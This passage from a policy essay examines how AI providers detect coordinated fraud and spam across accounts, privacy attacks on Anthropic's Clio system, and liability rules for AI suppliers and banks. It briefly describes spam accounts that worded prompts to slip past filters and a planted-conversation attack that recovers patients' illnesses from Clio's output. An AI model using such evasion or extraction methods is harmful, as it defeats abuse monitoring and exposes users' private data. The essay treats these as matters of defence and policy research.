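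These links can be misleading, because unrelated people may share a connection, and most accounts in a group that does belong together may contain no misuse. In another case from the September report, Anthropic traced an account's logins to internet connections that a group of banned accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it. In a third case, investigators connected nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

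Accounts can also resemble each other in their behavior. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on influence campaigns on the messaging service Telegram, describes how researchers moved from judging single accounts to looking for groups that act alike, for example by posting the same links within a short time. Language models weaken methods that rely on repeated wording, because they can paraphrase or translate each message in a campaign.

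An AI provider has an advantage over a social network in detecting misuse across accounts. If one operator creates thirty shop pages in different styles, the social network sees the pages, but the provider also sees the instructions that produced them, which the operator has less reason to vary.

Newer systems use both the connections between accounts and the meaning of what they write. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one called FraudSquad, which looks for AI-written spam reviews. It treats the reviews as a network and adds a numerical representation of each review's meaning. Accounts that post at the same times and write in similar ways then stand out as a group. This could catch a seller who has a chatbot write five hundred reviews of a kettle, even though each review might seem genuine on its own.

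### Grouping conversations by meaning

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. The system groups similar conversations and an analyst decides whether any of the groups look odd, whereas most abuse filters look for what their designers anticipated.

Claude first reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, sometimes many thousands. It places one central point per group, assigns each conversation to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last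 two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude then reads a sample of the answers in each group, writes a title and description for it, and arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to narrower groups.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At that price the boot shop's 20,000 would cost about $10.

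The groups depend on which question Claude answers. A question about topic would probably scatter the boot and garden-furniture chats among genuine retailers' chats. A question about the user's prompting style, which Tamkin and colleagues also suggest, might bring the thirty shops together, because one person wrote all the instructions. Staff could also ask whether the customer complains that an order never arrived. Honest shops receive a few such complaints, but a fake shop would receive them from almost every buyer who came back to the chat, at least until the operator closed it.

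### The spam network

*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, reports that in late September 2024 Clio found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for keywords that would push websites up search results. The accounts used similar prompts, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* adds that the accounts had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past the company's filters. Their conversations appeared on Clio's map as a cluster separate from the common uses. Anthropic's trust and safety team investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine," Miles McCain of Anthropic told Platformer. Generating keywords became abuse in this case because many accounts were doing it for free.

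Anthropic's rules prohibit this kind of coordinated abuse, so finding the pattern was enough to establish a violation. The boot shop would be harder to judge. Running thirty shops from one account breaks no rule, and a web agency with thirty clients would look much the same, so staff would still need some evidence that the boots did not exist.

Clio also found a group of accounts using the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. Anthropic has not said how many accounts the spam network had or how much spam it produced. The three cases show that the method can work, but not how many networks it misses.

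### How accurate the groups are

To test how accurately Clio sorts conversations by subject, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write conversations on known subjects. Clio placed 94 per cent of 19,476 ordinary conversations under the right one of 20 headings, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was above 92 per cent in all 15 languages tested. It fell to 84 per cent for 19,488 conversations on harmful subjects, which had 18 headings. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping headings, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

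They also checked real conversations by hand and found that 96 per cent of 200 summaries were accurate. On average, about 3 per cent of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

Sorting conversations by subject is easier than spotting fraud. A stricter test would hide a known ring of abusive accounts among innocent ones and count how often staff found it. Claude also wrote the test conversations it later sorted, which may have made them easier to sort than real ones.

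The group titles can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that Claude's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. A group titled "run fraudulent online shops" might therefore include legitimate shops, and staff would have to read the conversations to find out. When Anthropic published Clio, its policy was to take no automatic action based on the groups alone.

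Clio did help correct other filters. Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' weapons. The classifiers had also missed translations of sexually explicit text. The same weakness in fraud classifiers would matter a good deal, because translation is one of the main things scammers want from a chatbot.

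### Privacy and the two versions of Clio

The research version of Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude leaves private details out of its summaries, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, Claude omits private details again when it describes each group, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent contained private information that could identify a person or a small group. About 1.5 per cent of the summaries did, and none of the final descriptions. Claude also made these counts. In an earlier test of this task, it was correct on 98 per cent of 1,237 difficult examples.

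Other researchers have since attacked a copy of the system on their own computers. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used invented medical chats and assumed the attacker could add conversations to the data. An attacker who knew only a patient's age, gender and one symptom recovered the patient's illness in up to 65 per cent of cases and almost never named the wrong one. The share of vulnerable chats fell when the data included many more conversations. The system's last privacy check, which also relies on a language model, failed to catch major leaks.

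Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring several defences, but the two sides still disagree about how realistic the attack is. In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) published data from a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic argues that planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume of traffic, and that an attacker would not know in advance which dates or questions a study would cover. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might well know this, and that the Imperial audit did not test for it.

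Random sampling makes it unlikely that an attacker could target one particular patient, but nobody can calculate how unlikely, and critics of Clio's design object to that. *Urania* (2025) offers a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost the same whether or not any one person's data were included. It describes groups only with keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) instead presents a system that adds random noise to statistics about the conversations, then uses a language model to put only those noisy statistics into words. The paper also notes that a user with many conversations can affect several groups at once, so a guarantee for each conversation would not be enough to protect each person.

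Such a guarantee would suit a study of how common fake shops are, but it would be useless for catching the operator, whose presence it is meant to hide.

Anthropic therefore uses a different version of Clio for safety work. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can trace this version's results to individual accounts. The safety version omits the minimum group size, which could hide a small ring of accounts, and the final privacy check. Only a few authorised staff can see the results, and they may read the conversations behind a suspicious group. This version protects users by restricting who can see the results, whereas the research version tries to make the results harmless to see.

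The safety version excludes some organisations whose agreements with Anthropic prevent it from retaining their data. It also covers only part of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, as the boot-shop operator does. The research pilot excluded these customers entirely, so its published data would contain none of the operator's conversations.

### How often a flag is right

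Even a good check can flag far more innocent accounts than abusive ones when abusers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are abusive. Its check flags 90 per cent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That produces 9,000 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of flags are correct. Banning every flagged account would ban about 11 innocent customers for each abuser.

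Grouping the accounts can turn a much worse check into a better one. Suppose the abusers work in rings of 50 accounts, and the provider can link the accounts in each ring. It also links innocent accounts into groups of 50, such as the staff of an office. It then acts only if at least five accounts in a group have a flag. If each account has a chance q of a flag, the chance that a group reaches five is

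1 − Σ C(50, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(50 − k), summed over k from 0 to 4

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts out of 50. For an innocent group, with q at 1 per cent, the answer is about 0.015 per cent. For a ring it is about 98 per cent, even if the check now catches only 20 per cent of abusive accounts.

The 10 million accounts form 200,000 groups, of which 200 are rings. Staff would have to review about 225 groups, and 196 of them would be rings.

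This holds only if false alarms are independent, meaning that a false flag on one innocent account does not make a false flag on another in the same group more likely. In an office or school they may not be. If a teacher sets an exercise on phishing, for example, a whole class might ask the chatbot for a fake bank email in one afternoon. If only 200 of the innocent groups, about one in a thousand, have a shared reason of this kind, and it raises each account's chance of a false flag to 20 per cent, those groups will look exactly like rings.

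| Rule | Innocent accounts or groups flagged | Abusive accounts or rings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag on an account, 90% detection | 99,900 accounts | 9,000 accounts | 8% |
| Five flags in a group of 50, 20% detection | 29 groups | 196 rings | 87% |
| Five flags in a group of 50, with 200 classes or offices that share a reason | 225 groups | 196 rings | 47% |

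Staff could tell a school from a misuse ring fairly quickly by reading a few conversations from each group, and 421 groups is a manageable number to review. An automatic ban would shut out entire classes.

The method also depends heavily on how many of a ring's accounts the provider can link. If it can link only ten of 50, those ten have about a 3 per cent chance of collecting five flags. If the provider acted on two flags instead, it would catch 62 per cent of such partial rings, but also about 0.4 per cent of innocent groups of ten. With a million groups, only about one in eight of those it acted on would be abusive.

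Grouping accounts also can't reveal misuse if the chats themselves show no sign of it. If the operator's chats about boots are flagged no more often than other users' chats, fifty of the operator's accounts will look like any other fifty. Complaints about missing parcels would be more useful here than a better filter for suspicious language.

### Adding up weak signals over time

A provider can also add up what one account does over weeks or months. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) studied users who spread a harmful project over many conversations that each look harmless. They compared three detectors on 336 test cases that mixed attempts at misuse with real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6 per cent of the misuse, although 96.2 per cent of its flags were correct.

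The second detector picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. It caught 72.0 per cent. The third, Magnet, caught 75.0 per cent. Experts first list the components that a given kind of attack needs. A language model then reads the AI's output in each conversation and adds any component it finds to the user's record. Magnet flags the record once it contains enough components of any one attack.

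If half of the test cases were misuse, Magnet's lead over the second detector is about five cases. Almost all the improvement came from looking at the whole history, which both detectors did.

Neither detector could run on real traffic without human supervision. On the same assumption about the test cases, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the innocent cases. If one real customer in a thousand were an abuser, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Isak and Dressman tested just two kinds of attack, and Magnet cannot find an attack whose components nobody has listed. Magnet follows a single user account, and Isak and Dressman leave linking accounts through payments, devices or network addresses to future work.

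Fraud would be hard to cover with such a list, because a fake shop has photographs, a size chart and a returns policy, just as a real one does. The useful entries would be combinations that are rare in honest businesses, such as several shop names with one bank account, or delivery dates for goods that no supplier has sent.

A provider could keep Magnet's ticks after it has deleted the conversations. The ticks reveal much less than the conversations, but they can still do harm. For example, a web designer who builds login pages might have several ticks on the phishing list.

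### Sharing between companies

The dating-app studio used at least three models. Claude held the conversations, another company's small model suggested replies for the paid workers, and an image model made pictures for the profiles. When work is split across several providers, each provider sees only its own part. Anthropic therefore shared its findings with the other AI companies, gave Apple and Google details of the apps' publishers, and published some web domains, app names and a network address.

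Web domains and app names are easy to share because they usually identify a business, but personal details are harder. For the data it gives to researchers, Anthropic borrows a test from draft European guidance on anonymisation, which requires that nobody be able to single out a person's record, match it with information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. A signal meant to help another company find the same offender fails this test because it must be matched with that company's records.

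Companies can exchange hashes of bank account numbers instead of the numbers themselves, as they do with abuse images, but this does little to hide the numbers. A British sort code and account number have only 14 digits between them, so a computer can hash every possible combination and find the match.

Companies therefore need a legal reason to share such details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but a company must share no more than is necessary and must weigh the interests of the person concerned. The US Stored Communications Act lets covered companies give customer records, but generally not the content of messages, to other private companies. It is stricter about giving either to the government. Under these rules, a company could share a list of payment cards more easily than the chats that made the cards suspicious, so the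 recipient would have to trust that the suspicion was justified.

Privacy is the main objection to all these methods, because a provider can't find one operator's shops without also comparing the conversations of customers who have done nothing wrong. Platformer notes that another company could use a tool like Clio for advertising, persuasion or surveillance, and might take less care with people's privacy. When providers share information about customers, it reaches companies those customers may never have dealt with.

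Sharing flags between companies also spreads mistakes. If a provider shared every flag from the first check in the table, about eleven in twelve of the people on its list would be innocent, and each could lose access to several services at once. If two companies flagged a customer because of the same list, a third company that counted both flags would be counting the same evidence twice. A company that receives a name should therefore look for evidence in its own records before it bans anyone, and should tell the customer where the report came from so that they know whom to ask for a correction.

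## Liability of those who supply the AI tool

Closing an operator's account may stop the next fraud, but it doesn't repay the people already defrauded. The law could require someone to repay them. Banks and online platforms have their own duties, but the chatbot's supplier is another candidate because, unlike the operator, it has a known name and address.

### Why a £40 loss rarely reaches a court

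Suppose suing would cost the woman who ordered the boots £150 in fees and lost wages (an invented figure). If she won back her £40 but had to cover those costs herself, she would be £110 worse off than if she hadn't sued. She can't sue anyway, because she doesn't know who the operator is.

If she sued the AI provider instead, she would struggle to prove that a chatbot wrote the replies and which company's chatbot it was, since probably only the provider's records could show this. She would also have to prove that the chatbot made a difference, even though the operator could have typed the same polite answers about sizes.

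A new European rule may help a little. It requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise it, and its grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A mark in a photograph of non-existent boots might show that AI made the picture. But providers have to do this only as far as is technically feasible, and a one-line reply about sizes leaves very little room for a mark.

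A class action can deal with many small losses by covering everyone with the same complaint in a single case. The 3,000 victims of the boot-shop fraud lost £120,000 between them, which might be enough for a lawyer to take the case. But if only 2 per cent of them report it, the lawyer starts with 60 names and £2,400 in claims, and has to find the other 2,940 people.

Legislators can also fix the damages for each violation, so that victims don't have to prove a loss. At a hypothetical £500 per violation, the woman's claim would be worth more than it cost her to bring, and the claims of all 3,000 victims would come to £1.5 million. Fixed damages suit a defendant who repeated the same unlawful act many times, as the operator did, but they would be harsh on the operator's supplier. If a court counted each of the 20,000 conversations as a violation, the supplier would owe £10 million because of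 a customer who might have paid it £200.

A regulator can act for everyone without waiting for a victim to come forward. In the United States, the FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that to prove deception the agency must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that mattered to them, but not that it misled any particular person. That removes most of the boot buyer's difficulties, but the chatbot's seller told her nothing. To reach the seller, the FTC would have to use means-and-instrumentalities liability, and its main attempt to do so with a generative AI tool ended badly.

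### A tool that wrote reviews

Rytr, an American company, sells subscriptions to an AI writing assistant. From April 2021 the assistant had a "Testimonial & Review" tool, one of 43 options, which also included emails and blogs. Users chose a language and a tone, typed a few words and received up to three drafts.

The FTC's *Complaint* gives examples of how much the tool made up. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review as a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. For another user, it praised a roofing company as a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years.

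An unlimited subscription cost $29 a month. In December 2022 one subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, at less than a tenth of a cent each. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and a third produced hundreds for garage-door repair companies in 13 cities. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

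If the subscribers posted these reviews, the harm would be spread thinly across many people and businesses. A shopper might pay a little too much for a poor bag, and an honest garage-door company might lose a few customers without knowing why.

In September 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to bring two charges against Rytr. The means-and-instrumentalities charge was that Rytr had given its users the means to write false reviews. The second charge was that offering the tool was an unfair practice. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC argued that shoppers couldn't protect themselves because the reviews looked genuine.

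Rytr agreed to a settlement that banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing customer reviews or advertised for that purpose. It had already withdrawn its review-writing tool, so in practice the ban stopped it from bringing the tool back. A subscriber who wanted fake reviews could still ask a general chatbot for them.

Consumer Reports (2024), an American consumer organisation, supported the case and blamed the persistence of fake reviews on a lack of consequences for offenders and for the platforms that tolerate them. Three other consumer groups asked the FTC to go further and make Rytr restrict prompts clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) rejected this request in its replies to the public comments because it considered the ban broad enough.

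The groups' proposal fitted the evidence better than the ban did. The FTC's most damaging facts were about quantity. A limit of, say, 20 reviews a month would have stopped the handbag subscriber within minutes, while leaving the tool available to someone who wanted help describing a holiday cottage.

Trade groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the FTC was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could misuse. The FTC answered that the case rested on its particular facts and that offering to write reviews was not in itself illegal. It made the order final in December 2024.

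The order lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, with the company's consent. This was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Ferguson, who had voted against the case, was by then the FTC's chairman.

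### Knowledge and lawful uses

The White House plan explains the timing, but the FTC also gave legal reasons that would apply under any president. These reasons draw on the history of the doctrine, which Ferguson traces to a 1922 Supreme Court case. The Winsted Hosiery Company had sold clothing with labels that falsely described it as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

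The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists the circumstances in which the agency and the courts have since used the doctrine. Some suppliers wrote the misleading sales material. Others sold an inherently deceptive product. Earlier cases of this kind involved punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. Still others sold a legitimate product but knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to deceive people. For example, the Waltham Watch Company licensed its name to a firm that passed off other clocks as Waltham's. An appeals court held Waltham liable in 1963 because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

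In 2024 the FTC's majority in effect treated Rytr's tool as a punch board, with little or no legitimate use. Ferguson replied that he might have supported the case if this were true, but that it was plainly false, because people could use the tool to draft honest reviews and then correct the drafts. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that a draft might even improve an honest review, because someone who reads an invented claim that a dog shampoo reduced shedding might remember that their own dog now sheds more, and write that instead.

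This point is fair about the tool, but it doesn't describe the heaviest users well. Someone who generates 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month cannot be giving honest opinions on all of them. The order that cancelled the settlement mentions users who generated "hundreds or even thousands of reviews", which greatly understates the complaint's figures.

The gap in the FTC's evidence was more serious. Both dissenters stressed that the agency hadn't identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. It had the text of at least some of the reviews and might have found copies by searching shopping sites for their wording. Even a few matches would have answered the dissenters' main factual objection.

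The FTC also did not allege that Rytr knew what its subscribers were doing. Ferguson argued that the law requires such knowledge before it treats a product with both lawful and unlawful uses as a means of deception. Otherwise, he said, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be guilty too. He compared the tool to the video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that selling video recorders did not infringe copyright, because they had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the Court allowed claims against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because the company had set out to promote copying.

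The FTC's first draft of its recent rule against impersonating governments and businesses would have made suppliers liable, with no mention of what they knew. After many people objected, the agency dropped that part and proposed a new version that covered only suppliers who knew or had reason to know their product would be used for impersonation.

A weakness of the comparison with pencils is that a pencil maker never sees what its customers write. Rytr's records showed who had generated 83,000 reviews and for which services. An official could reasonably argue that a company with such records had "reason to know" about the fakes even if nobody there read them. The FTC didn't make that argument in its complaint, and no court considered the case because Rytr settled.

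The Rytr case has limited reach, since the order bound one company for a year. The FTC currently holds that a tool with honest uses is lawful unless its supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer is using it to deceive. A future commission could read the law differently, though it would have to explain why the published reasoning was wrong.

Under this reading, the boot-shop operator's AI provider would not be liable for fake shops it hadn't noticed. It could be liable if its staff discovered that the thirty shops were fake and left the account open, as Waltham had left its licensee alone. A service that advertised itself to criminals as a writer of scam messages would be at greater risk of liability, since it would look much like Grokster.

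A liability rule that depends on knowledge can discourage providers from monitoring for abuse, because the fraud they find could later be used as evidence against them. A provider that doesn't monitor can plead ignorance. The incentive not to monitor is weaker the more readily courts would find that a company that never looked had "reason to know".

### The European ban on nudification apps

European legislators avoided the question of suppliers' knowledge in dealing with apps that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Such apps have been downloaded more than 705 million times worldwide, according to Euronews (2026). Pressure for a ban grew after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that users created and shared large numbers of sexualised fakes of women and girls.

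The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system whose purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks them if it sells a more general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the misuse and correct any that people observe or report. The legislators' examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and giving the public a way to complain. Safeguards need not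 be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and reduce the risk enough.

Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden images. Regulators can act against a provider without finding any of these users or proving that the provider knew what a particular customer was doing. They have to show what the system does and which safeguards it lacks, and they can test both themselves. The ban sets no minimum amount of harm, so regulators can act even if each victim's complaint concerns a single picture.

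The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million, while an app maker with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €35,000. A small firm might treat that as a business expense. The ban therefore gives large AI companies a strong reason to improve their filters, but is a weaker threat to people who make apps only for this purpose.

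EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but criticises the legislators for rushing the ban through when the AI Act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

The ban is too recent to have shown results. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, notes that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban's effect will also be hard to separate from that of older laws. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists four regulators, two of them British, that had already opened investigations into AI-generated sexual images such as Grok's.

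This approach would be difficult to copy for fraud, because a sexual image of a recognisable person is itself strong evidence of what the tool did, while a polite answer about boot sizes isn't evidence of fraud. The image can't show whether the person consented, so the legislators expected providers of tools meant for such images to distribute the tools in a way that lets the providers collect proof of consent.

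A similar rule for sales chatbots might require providers to ask business customers for proof that they are genuine traders. It would deter lazy operators, but a determined one could use a stolen identity, as fraudsters do to enrol ghost students in Californian colleges.

The European test would have suited Rytr's tool better because a regulator would not have needed to claim that the tool had no honest use. Fake reviews were a foreseeable result of a service that wrote unlimited reviews from two or three words of input, and a monthly cap would have been an easy safeguard.

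### Laws that miss small frauds

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause. It is meant mainly for injuries and damaged property, but the boot buyer has lost only money. She would also struggle to name a defect, because the chatbot answered her questions well and it was the operator who deceived her by choosing not to send any boots.

California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models do not help her either, because they cover only catastrophes. States could still pass laws aimed at smaller harms, and state officials might bring the kind of case the FTC has abandoned. The federal government has tried to discourage them. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that on 11 December 2025, less than two weeks before the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, the White House issued an executive order on federal pre-emption (federal law overriding state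 law) of state AI laws.

British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may do more to clarify liability than any of these laws. The case concerns killings, but it also raises the question of what a provider must do once its reviewers have found a dangerous user. If the court decides that OpenAI had a duty to act on what its staff knew, lawyers for fraud victims will cite the decision, although a judge could easily limit it to threats to life.

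### What liability would change

Supporters of provider liability argue that a provider can spread the cost. If frauds that used one provider's models cost victims £2 million a year, and the provider had a million customers, it could repay every victim by charging each customer £2 more a year. This argument is strong when a fraud has taken all of someone's savings, but much weaker when 3,000 people lose £40 each, because the loss is already spread among many people.

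Prevention is a better argument for liability. Suppose that monitoring costs the provider £500,000 a year and prevents £800,000 of fraud. Society gains from the monitoring, but a provider that doesn't pay for the fraud saves money by not monitoring. Liability would give the provider a reason to spend the £500,000, and only the provider can compare all 20,000 conversations.

Liability could also make a provider far too cautious. Say that an account has a chance p of belonging to a fraudster. If the provider keeps a fraudster, it has to pay X in compensation. If it bans an honest customer, it loses Y in profit. A provider that cares only about money will ban the account when p × X is greater than (1 − p) × Y, or in other words when

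p > Y ÷ (X + Y)

If the provider had to repay all the boot-shop victims, X would be £120,000. If an honest customer were worth £200 to the provider, it would ban anyone with more than about a 1 in 600 chance of being a fraudster. In the last section's invented example, a flagged account had only an 8 per cent chance of being abusive, but a fully liable provider would ban every one. It would not count an honest shopkeeper's losses from the ban unless the shopkeeper could also sue.

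The same formula helps explain why some companies act so rarely. Meta's internal threshold for banning advertisers was 95 per cent certainty of fraud. That makes financial sense only if banning an honest advertiser costs the company at least 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one.

Lawmakers could take a middle course and make a provider hand over only what the fraudster had paid it. The provider would then lose about as much by serving a fraudster as by banning an honest customer, so it would ban accounts that were more likely than not to be fraudulent. But victims would get almost nothing. If a fraudster had paid £200 and had 3,000 victims, each would get less than 7p. A payment large enough to compensate them would lead the provider to ban too many customers, unless the law excused providers that took reasonable care.

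Bans also have less effect when the operator can download a model instead. The European ban partly allows for this, because the corrections it considers reasonable depend partly on how the developer released its system, including whether it was open source. A developer cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. If strict liability applied only to companies that keep control of their models, it would push customers, including some fraudsters, towards models that nobody monitors.

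Ferguson adds a concern about free speech. Rytr's product helped people write, and the majority's theory would have allowed the FTC to ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. The same concern applies to a provider that refuses to help with any text that might be part of a scam, since it would also refuse to help with warnings to customers, crime novels and training for bank staff.

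A duty that begins with a warning would avoid some of these problems. Suppose that several customers of the boot shops complain, and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau sends the shops' names to the main AI providers. Only the company with the operator's account would find a match. If it then left the account open without a good reason, it would have to compensate anyone who lost money afterwards. A provider could no longer gain by not looking for misuse, and after several independent complaints it would be fairly unlikely to ban an honest shop. In the United States, the Waltham Watch decision already points in this direction.

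Victims who had paid before the warning would still get nothing from the provider, and the operator might have closed the shops by then. The Bureau would also have to check the complaints, because a rival could otherwise get an honest shop banned with a few false reports.

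## Duties on banks and online platforms: what they changed

A duty that begins with a warning doesn't help people who have already paid, but since October 2024 British banks have had to refund many of them, even if nobody finds the fraudster. The Payment Systems Regulator made the rules cover every method of authorised push payment fraud, so a victim doesn't need to show that a chatbot was involved.

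A new duty on banks or platforms can serve as a natural experiment because it starts on a known date, so researchers can compare what happened before and after. Britain has the most thorough results so far. Singapore, Australia and the European Union have divided the losses differently and have far fewer results.

### Two claims under the British rules

A customer claims from their own bank, which normally has five working days to pay or refuse. The bank can pause this period while it waits for information, but it must decide within 35 working days. It has to refund at most £85,000 per claim. The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 and cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Customers have 13 months from their last payment to claim. A bank can refuse anyone who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but it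 has to prove the negligence. It can't use this exception if a customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

The *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) govern Faster Payments, Britain's main system for bank transfers. They require the bank that received the money to repay half of the refund. The customer's bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 from the refund, but the banks calculate the receiving bank's half as if the full £100 had been deducted, even if nothing was. Vulnerable customers pay no excess, so for them the banks split the loss equally.

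| Claim | Victim gets back | Victim's bank pays | Receiving bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40, full excess | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £40, no excess | £40 | £40 | £0 |
| £40, vulnerable victim | £40 | £20 | £20 |
| £4,000, full excess | £3,900 | £1,950 | £1,950 |
| £4,000, no excess | £4,000 | £2,050 | £1,950 |
| £4,000, vulnerable victim | £4,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

If all 3,000 victims of the invented boot-shop operator had paid by bank transfer and claimed, and none of them was vulnerable, the operator's bank would owe nothing. If the operator had instead taken the same total of £120,000 from 30 people, at £4,000 each, the bank would owe £58,500. The refund rules therefore give the operator's bank a strong financial reason to stop large frauds and almost none to stop very small ones, although it is the only bank that could see all the small payments arrive. It must still report suspected money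 laundering, and it still learns of each claim.

The regulator could restore the incentive by making the receiving bank pay half of the whole loss, without deducting the excess. The operator's bank would then owe up to £60,000, and each victim could get £20 back.

The excess is less of a burden for someone who pays a scammer several times, because it applies once per claim. A customer who later discovers more payments in the same scam doesn't pay it again. A man who sent three train fares of £40 would have a claim for £120 and would get back at least £20.

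Victims of small frauds do best when a bank freezes the money before the fraudster moves it. If the victim's bank has refunded nothing, all the recovered money goes to the victim, so the boot buyer could get her whole £40 back. In the £4,000 case, if the victim's bank deducted the full excess from the refund, the two banks recover what they paid and the victim gets the remaining £100.

The regulator allowed the excess to give customers a reason to stay careful. The cost of handling claims is another argument for it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that administration and reporting under the policies cost payment firms £13 million to £14 million a year. Customers made about 292,000 claims a year, so each one cost roughly £46. A bank may therefore spend more investigating a £40 claim than it would refund.

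It would be cheaper to refund low-value claims without much investigation. Frontier Economics mentions a firm that refunded such claims and did not ask the receiving bank for its half. The firm also left these refunds out of its data for the regulator, so the official figures for small frauds are too low by an unknown amount.

### Who gets refunds

Between October 2024 and March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims, and banks accepted 301,500 of them as eligible, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Victims got back £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in the accepted claims. Banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five working days. The average loss in an accepted claim was roughly £1,190, about 30 times what the boot buyer lost.

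The 88 per cent figure excludes claims that banks rejected, which were almost a third of the total. People who bought from a fake shop are especially at risk of having a claim rejected, because a bank can mistake the case for a civil dispute with a genuine trader.

Frontier Economics used a broader measure, the share of all confirmed losses that banks refunded, and found that it rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Victims received about £39 million a year more than they would have at the old rate.

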